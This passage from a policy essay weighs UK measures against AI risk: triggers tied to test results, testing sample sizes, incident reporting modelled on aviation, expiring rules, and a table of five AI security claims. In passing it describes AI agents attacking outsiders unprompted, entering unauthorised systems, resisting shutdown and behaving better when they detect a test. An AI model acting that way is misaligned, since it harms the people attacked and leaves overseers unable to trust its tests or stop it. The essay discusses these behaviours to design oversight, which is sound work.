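These objections are weaker against the general concern about AI than against some of the proposed measures. Even the sceptical superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is far above the odds in Pascal's mugging, so it would be wrong to dismiss the whole subject on those grounds. But a measure that removes a millionth of that risk lowers it by only about four in a billion, which is small enough for the objections to apply.

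Two rules would prevent most abuses of the break-even calculation. First, a government could count only people alive today. The potential loss would still be large enough to justify serious spending. Second, it could require anyone proposing a measure to explain, step by step, how it would reduce the risk, so that officials could challenge each step. Governments shouldn't fund a proposal if the case for it depends on counting trillions of future people or on an unexplained chance of success.

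### Choosing measures that survive a mistake

Protecting AI companies from theft is worth doing whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or never. So is keeping backups and paper procedures in hospitals, which would help after a cyber attack, a power cut or a faulty software update. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* describes five official scenarios for 2030, ranging from a "slow burn" to a take-off, which the government can use to find more such measures. A measure that helps in all five deserves priority over one that helps in only the most extreme.

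For more expensive measures, Parliament could set a trigger, a test result that brings a rule into force. For example, it could require a developer to check the identity of anyone who uses a model's hacking abilities, and to show that outsiders can't steal the model's weights, once the model breaks into a network as hard as Zero Energy in at least half its attempts. Such a rule would have cost almost nothing until OpenAI's Astra models reached that standard. Sceptics who expected no model to meet the trigger could have accepted the rule, as could worried people who expected one to.

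A trigger has to allow for progress between tests. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months and AISI tests every six months, that length could more than triple before the next test. A government that considered models dangerous once they could complete 100-hour tasks would need to set its trigger at about 30 hours. It would also have to apply the rule to models that companies use only internally.

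Triggers are only as reliable as the tests they depend on, and companies shouldn't assess their own models. Independent testers also need to run enough trials. If a model behaves well in 100 tests, its true rate of bad behaviour could still be as high as about 3%. Anthropic already runs about 30,000 agents at once, and if each did one similar task, about 900 would misbehave at that rate. To be reasonably confident that the rate was below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 tests with no bad behaviour, assuming the model doesn't behave better when it detects a test.

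Incident reports can reveal problems that tests miss, and aviation has a good model. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and looks for patterns in the reports before anyone dies. Before Britain could copy this for AI, people would have to agree on what to report. In work for the government, summarised by the House of Lords Library, RAND recommended a shared definition of loss of control and clear criteria for detecting it. A simpler starting point would be to report any case in which an AI agent gets into a system it wasn't authorised to use.

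If companies had been required to report warning signs within a few days, outsiders would have learned of the ones at OpenAI about six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. They might have misunderstood the signs too, but someone who had received similar reports from other companies would have had a better chance of understanding them.

Costly or intrusive measures should also expire unless Parliament renews them. The Coronavirus Act 2020 gave ministers emergency powers, most of which ended after two years, and MPs voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary ones. A limit on very large training runs could last 18 months, with AISI publishing the evidence before each vote. Sceptics might be more willing to accept a rule if they knew it would end by default should it prove mistaken, but companies would also know when to lobby.

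### Sorting the five claims

The table applies these methods to the five claims about AI and security. It sorts the claims by the kind of evidence available, not by how serious they are.

| Claim | Seen by December 2026 | Still speculative | Worth doing now | Trigger for stronger measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence may come soon | AI speeds up some AI research | AI that improves itself with little human work | Give officials legal access to company data | Several companies show a large speed-up that outsiders confirm |
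| It may escape control | Agents attack outsiders without instructions, and people stop them | An escape that people can't reverse | Require incident reports and working monitors | An agent keeps running after a serious attempt to shut it down |
| It may cause extinction | Nothing | The whole claim | Fund safety research and ways to verify a treaty | The triggers for the first two claims |
| AI helps attackers | More AI-assisted cyber attacks | Beginners making biological weapons | Fix flaws faster and repeat laboratory trials | Beginners with AI clearly outperform those without it in the laboratory |
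| Military AI kills wrongly or makes war likelier | Strikes on wrong targets, with AI's share disputed | A war that AI starts | Keep logs and set minimum times for checking targets | Officers miss many more planted errors when they use AI |

Four of the five claims have both a near-term part and a speculative part. A minister who calls cyber attacks near-term and loss of control speculative would be roughly right about the worst outcomes, but would overlook the AI agents that have already attacked real companies. A minister who treats all misuse as near-term would overstate how much AI has so far helped people trying to make biological weapons.

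Policymakers also need triggers based on different tests for different parts of a claim. Planting errors in target lists can show whether officers trust the lists too much, but not whether rival governments would fight over superintelligence. To judge that, diplomats would have to watch for signs such as rivals moving AI research onto military bases or threatening each other's data centres.

Extinction is the only one of the five claims of which no part has been observed. Clear proof would come too late to act on, so any rule meant to prevent extinction has to respond to an earlier warning sign. The best candidates are an agent that people struggle to shut down and strong evidence that AI is improving itself faster than anyone can check it. Governments would have to agree in advance how to respond to each, since they might have only weeks to act.
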